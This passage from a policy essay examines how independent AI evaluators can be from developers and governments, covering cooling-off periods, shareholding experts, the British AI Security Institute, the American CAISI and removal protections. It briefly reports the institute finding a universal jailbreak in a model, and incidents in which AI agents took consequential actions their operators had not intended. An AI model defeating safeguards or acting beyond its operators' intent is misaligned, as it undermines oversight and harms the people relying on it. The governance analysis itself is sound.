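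These measures protect secrets but may weaken independence. An assessor who works with only one developer comes to know and depend on that company alone, and on the FDA's committees, members with exclusive ties to one company cast the most favourable votes. An observer in the room would also discourage employees from speaking freely.

The protocol that OpenAI published in November 2026 for its embedded assessments provides for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period is a set time a person must wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it has examined. If an assessor must wait before taking a job at OpenAI, she has less reason to slant her report to get hired, which protects the public. A wait before an assessor who leaves OpenAI can work at Anthropic instead protects OpenAI's secrets. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions between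 industry and auditing, which would also cover an OpenAI employee who leaves to become an assessor.

OpenAI can screen assessors' staff, in many cases every member of a team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company could use this power to exclude former employees who left as critics while accepting those who left on good terms. A rule that treated all former employees alike would prevent this.

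### How long to wait

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared EU criteria for independent experts on AI with those of the European Medicines Agency. The AI criteria cover shared staff, ownership, contracts and similar links over the previous 12 months. The medicines agency excludes experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and its rules also cover consultancy and strategic advice. Under a 12-month rule, an engineer who left a developer 13 months ago could examine a model whose training she helped plan.

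An engineer who has been away from frontier models for three years, though, may know little about how developers now train them. A more precise rule would permanently bar her from evaluating her own work, bar her for a year or two from evaluating anything else at her old company, and let her evaluate its competitors. European standards on this are not yet settled. In mid-2026 the European Commission (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that evaluators should have when developers engage them.

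Waiting periods before a job at a developer reduce the temptation but do not remove it. In the earlier example, a one-year wait would leave the employee two years of higher pay instead of three, and the job's contribution to B would fall from $270,000 to $180,000. The developer could make up the difference with a signing bonus. An evaluation body may also be unable to enforce the wait. California, where many AI organisations have their offices, voids most contracts that stop employees from taking another job, so the restriction may have to come from a statute or from a promise by the developer. Lawyers would need to draft such a promise narrowly, because agreements not to hire another organisation's staff can break competition law.

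American rating agencies have another safeguard that raises d, the chance of exposure. When an analyst goes to work for a company she helped to rate within the past year, the agency must check whether her conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. AI evaluators could do the same. If a researcher left for a developer within a year of testing its model, a colleague could reread her notes, compare her drafts with the published report, and rerun some of her tests on a stored copy of the model. The evaluator would need the developer's agreement only if it had to ask for access to the model again, and the researcher could still take the job.

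| Safeguard | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in each report | Warns readers about known ties | Ties that nobody asks about |
| Recusal | Keeps a conflicted person off one evaluation | The influence of a director who still sets colleagues' pay |
| Sale of shares | Ends the interest in the share price | Friendships and hopes of a job |
| Wait before judging a former employer | Lets loyalties and inside knowledge fade | Shares kept after leaving |
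| Wait before joining a developer | Makes the job worth less | Signing bonuses |
| Public register of interests | Lets journalists and rivals find omissions | Hopes that leave no record |
| Review after a departure | Makes exposure more likely | Bias in the choice of tests |

### When most experts own shares

These safeguards are hardest to apply in a small field. Suppose that 60 people in the world can reliably tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and that 40 used to work for developers and still hold shares: 16 in company A, 14 in company B and 10 in company C. A quarter of each group, including the other 20, would take a job with an evaluator. An evaluator needs six of them to examine a model from company A.

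If the evaluator bars anyone who owns shares in any developer, 20 people remain and it can hire five of them, one fewer than the team needs. If it bars only those with shares in company A, 44 remain and it can hire 11. The second rule works better here, but it lets in people with shares in B and C, who might gain from a harsh report on A. They would also share A's interest in keeping quiet about any flaw common to all three companies' models. The evaluator could give people without shares a majority on the team and give one of them the final word on the report.

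Recusal stops working if one developer has trained most of the people in the field. If all 40 held shares in A, only five of the people the evaluator could hire would be free to examine A's model, whichever rule the evaluator chose. It would have to ask recruits to sell their shares. This is reasonable once a company's shares trade on a stock market, but owners of private shares may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. In the meantime, a recruit could sign an irrevocable promise to give any increase in the shares' value to a charity unconnected with AI. This is a partial remedy, because she would still lose money if the price fell. A gift to a relative, like Andy's to his sister, should not count as a remedy at all.

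Evaluators might object that rules of this kind will drive away the people they most need. They already struggle to hire experienced staff, and a researcher who would have to sell her shares, accept lower pay and give up the chance of returning to industry might reasonably stay in her current job. The FDA's committees give the objection some support, since they became more lenient after losing their members with conflicts of interest.

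But the objection is much stronger against a general bar on people from industry than against rules confined to one company and one report. An evaluator can let a shareholder explain how a developer's training system works, help design tests and search for flaws, as long as somebody without shares decides what the results mean. If she finds a way to break a safeguard, her colleagues can check it by repeating it. They have to rely on her much more when she judges that a borderline result is reassuring, so evaluators should reserve that work for their least conflicted people.

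## Government institutes and independence from politics

The politicians who fund a public institute and appoint its head have their own reasons to prefer some findings to others. The institute does seem to avoid most of the conflicts of interest that private evaluators face, because a government can pay its officials out of taxes and order them to sell their shares in AI companies.

### What public money buys

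One argument for a public tester is that taxes fund it, so no developer can cut its income by taking business elsewhere. But the institute then depends on a single funder, the government. Suppose a harsh report raises from 5% to 20% the chance that ministers will halve the institute's $10 million annual budget. The expected cost of the report is 0.15 × $5 million, or $750,000 a year, which adds to B in the inequality B > d × L just as a developer's fees would.

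The argument also assumes that the government wants accurate findings, because voters will blame it for a disaster it failed to foresee. But a minister who also hopes for investment from AI companies may want accurate findings about a model and still want to keep them secret.

Being part of the state does not guarantee access either. The European Commission can demand access by law. The British and American institutes have no such legal power and test by agreement, as METR does.

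The remaining premise is that a public body will tell the public what it finds. Defenders point out that ministers, unlike developers, answer to voters. This is an advantage, but voters can punish a minister for withholding a report only if they know it exists.

### The British institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute, concentrated its work on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There were respectable reasons to narrow the remit, but ministers did so by announcement. No act of Parliament specifies what the institute must examine, so another minister could change the remit the same way.

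The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has to both promote the industry and guard against its risks. Narayan told Parliament in September that Britain should develop, deploy and benefit from the most advanced AI (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In the same statement, Narayan cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published Narayan's speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

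That speech promised to consider stronger protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Giving the government's institute access therefore remains voluntary for developers.

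The institute also depended on a foreign government for access to new models. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. In a letter that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, after weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

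Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the American restriction as covering every testing body outside the United States, so it doesn't look like a punishment for anything the institute had published. But Britain regained its access through diplomacy, and a minister who has just negotiated that access has a reason to want the institute's next report worded gently.

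### What the institute's unfavourable reports show

The institute's publications are the best available evidence that a state body can be independent in practice. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes how the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) and published the result. In August and September 2026 the institute published further unfavourable reports on leading models. These publications show that it did not soften every awkward finding, even though it relied on developers' goodwill to see their next models and its government was eager for Britain to benefit from their products.

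The reports are better evidence that the institute is independent of developers than that it is independent of ministers. A warning that an American company's model is dangerous doesn't embarrass anyone in the British government, and it helps to justify the institute's budget. Readers also can't see what the institute toned down or never published.

Narayan's September statement listed the institute itself among the organisations that had reported incidents in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. The institute probably did not want to publicise this, but the minister repeated it to Parliament. The institute's independence would face a much harder test if it found an AI system unsafe just after the government had bought that system for the health service.

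By late October the institute's future was under political debate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. On 30 November the prime minister's office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. At the start of December 2026 the institute could communicate directly with the head of government, but its position still depended on ministers' support rather than a statute.

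### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

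The new remit gave the centre the job of promoting AI products as well as testing them. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, which included spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. The centre also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these built on older agreements that the parties had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives.

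CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who had been confirmed as NIST director earlier that month (NIST, 2026), became acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

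The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might have findings altered or toned down to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could happen. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and a president who took an interest in it could easily give it more, but he could also take the extra money away.

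According to the same report, the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had begun asking in August why its safety reports on AI systems had ceased. The centre had not stopped publishing entirely. By mid-November, NIST's news list included its guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But in late November, the centre's page on the NIST site, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, showed no assessment more recent than one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

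The gap may exist only because a small body without a permanent head produces less. But if the centre is completing assessments of American models and keeping them private, the public is missing the results that matter most to it, because those are the models most Americans use.

The page's title reflects another change of name. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The page describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The centre can evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but developers provide the models under voluntary agreements.

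### The June order and the October task force

Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the leading role in testing frontier models to other parts of the government. He had abandoned an earlier version on the day he was due to sign it, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CIO Dive. The final order asked developers for 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

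*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release such a model to other trusted partners. The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of several officials the departments in charge must consult.

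The NSA has computer security expertise that a small civilian centre would struggle to match, and some details of how a model attacks networks should stay secret. But the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and it requires no public report. It also rules out using this part to create a compulsory licence. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and if it does take part, the public may never learn what the government found.

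On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and have 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. If the period began with the announcement, the deadline is in early February 2027.

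The force coordinates the government's work and does not regulate companies or test models, but it might still influence which risks the testers study. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had insisted the force ensure American primacy, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). That aim is compatible with careful testing, since an unsafe model could harm the country's position. But an official who had to report that the leading American model was unfit for release would be giving the president unwelcome news without legal protection.

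### Legal protection from ministers

Legislatures can protect a public body from the politicians above it in several ways. A fixed term for its head stops a new government from replacing her at once. A rule that a minister may remove her only for cause, meaning misconduct or neglect, stops him from dismissing her over a finding. If the body has its own income or a budget fixed for several years, he cannot punish it by cutting its funding in the next budget. A duty to publish stops him from withholding the findings.

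Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, has several of these protections although it is not a regulator. A committee of MPs can veto the appointment or dismissal of its leaders. An act of 2011 requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year, so a minister who dislikes a forecast has to dispute it in public.

Neither AI institute appears to have any of the four protections in statute. But most of the British institute's staff are civil servants, whom departments must by law choose on merit and whose code requires impartiality. This gives them some protection when the government changes, but doesn't entitle them to publish a report against a minister's wishes. The American centre's director evidently had little protection, since the government could dismiss him within days of hiring him.

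The US Supreme Court has removed the strongest of these protections for most regulators. The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, was the model of an independent agency. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The law, as quoted in the ABA Journal, allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". If the terms were evenly spaced, a seat would fall vacant every 1.4 years (7 ÷ 5), and a new president would have to wait between 2.8 and 4.2 years to fill three seats, a majority.

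Trump dismissed two commissioners in March 2025 without giving a cause. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the restriction on removing commissioners violated the separation of powers, and overruled a 1935 precedent, as Jones Day (2026) explains. A president can now replace the commissioners at any time, so he no longer has to wait for their staggered terms to end. The same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court declined to extend this ruling to the Federal Reserve because of the historical tradition of independent control over monetary policy. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the dissenting justices warned that presidents could now dismiss the heads of many other agencies without cause, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

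The ruling did not affect the AI centre's director, who already had no such protection. It matters more for bodies that Congress has yet to create. For example, the president could dismiss the Under Secretary who would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act at any time, even for refusing a licence to a verifier that a favoured company wanted to hire.

A body that only tests and reports might be treated differently. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, so a testing institute could not count on being treated as an exception.

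Congress has safer options. It could put an institute in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so such an institute could test and publish but would have to leave fines and recalls to the executive. Congress could also require the existing centre to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days, since the Slaughter ruling concerned removal, not publication. A president could still dismiss a director who meant to comply, but everyone could see from the missed deadline that a report was overdue.

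American rulings do not bind Britain, where Parliament could give the institute all four protections in a short bill. A later Parliament could repeal them, though it would have to do so openly. But no British law could stop the White House from asking American companies not to share their models abroad.

### A private standard-setter

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, draws a more radical conclusion from the Slaughter ruling. He argues that every proposal for a federal AI regulator now ultimately depends on an official whom the president can fire at will. He proposes that an independent private body write the standards that frontier developers must meet, and that auditors check whether each developer meets them.

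Gadinis takes his model from accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. Gadinis says it was "a club" for 25 years. It reformed after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over board appointments but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use them.

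Under this design, a president who wanted a lenient standard would have to win over a foundation and several foreign authorities, which is much harder than dismissing one official at a single national agency. The design would also supply the agreed standard that AI auditors lack.

But much of this history depended on public authorities. The club reformed because the SEC could withhold its approval, and companies follow the standards because governments require them to. A private AI board would need similar backing, and in the United States that backing would probably come from officials who now answer to the president. Without it, developers could ignore a strict standard or deny the auditors access. Enron could choose and pay its own auditor even under good accounting standards, so Gadinis's auditors would also need protection from their clients.

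Critics of private oversight also ask who would answer for a bad decision. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". He was criticizing the current administration, but his point applies equally to a private board. If the board accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, it would impose that risk on people who had no vote on its members.

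A legislature could divide the work to meet both objections. The private board would write the technical standard and publish its reasons, while elected lawmakers would decide how much risk the public should bear. A public institute would have the legal right of access and would have to publish its results by a fixed date. A president could still appoint a timid head of the institute but could not quietly rewrite the standard, and outsiders could compare the published results with that standard.
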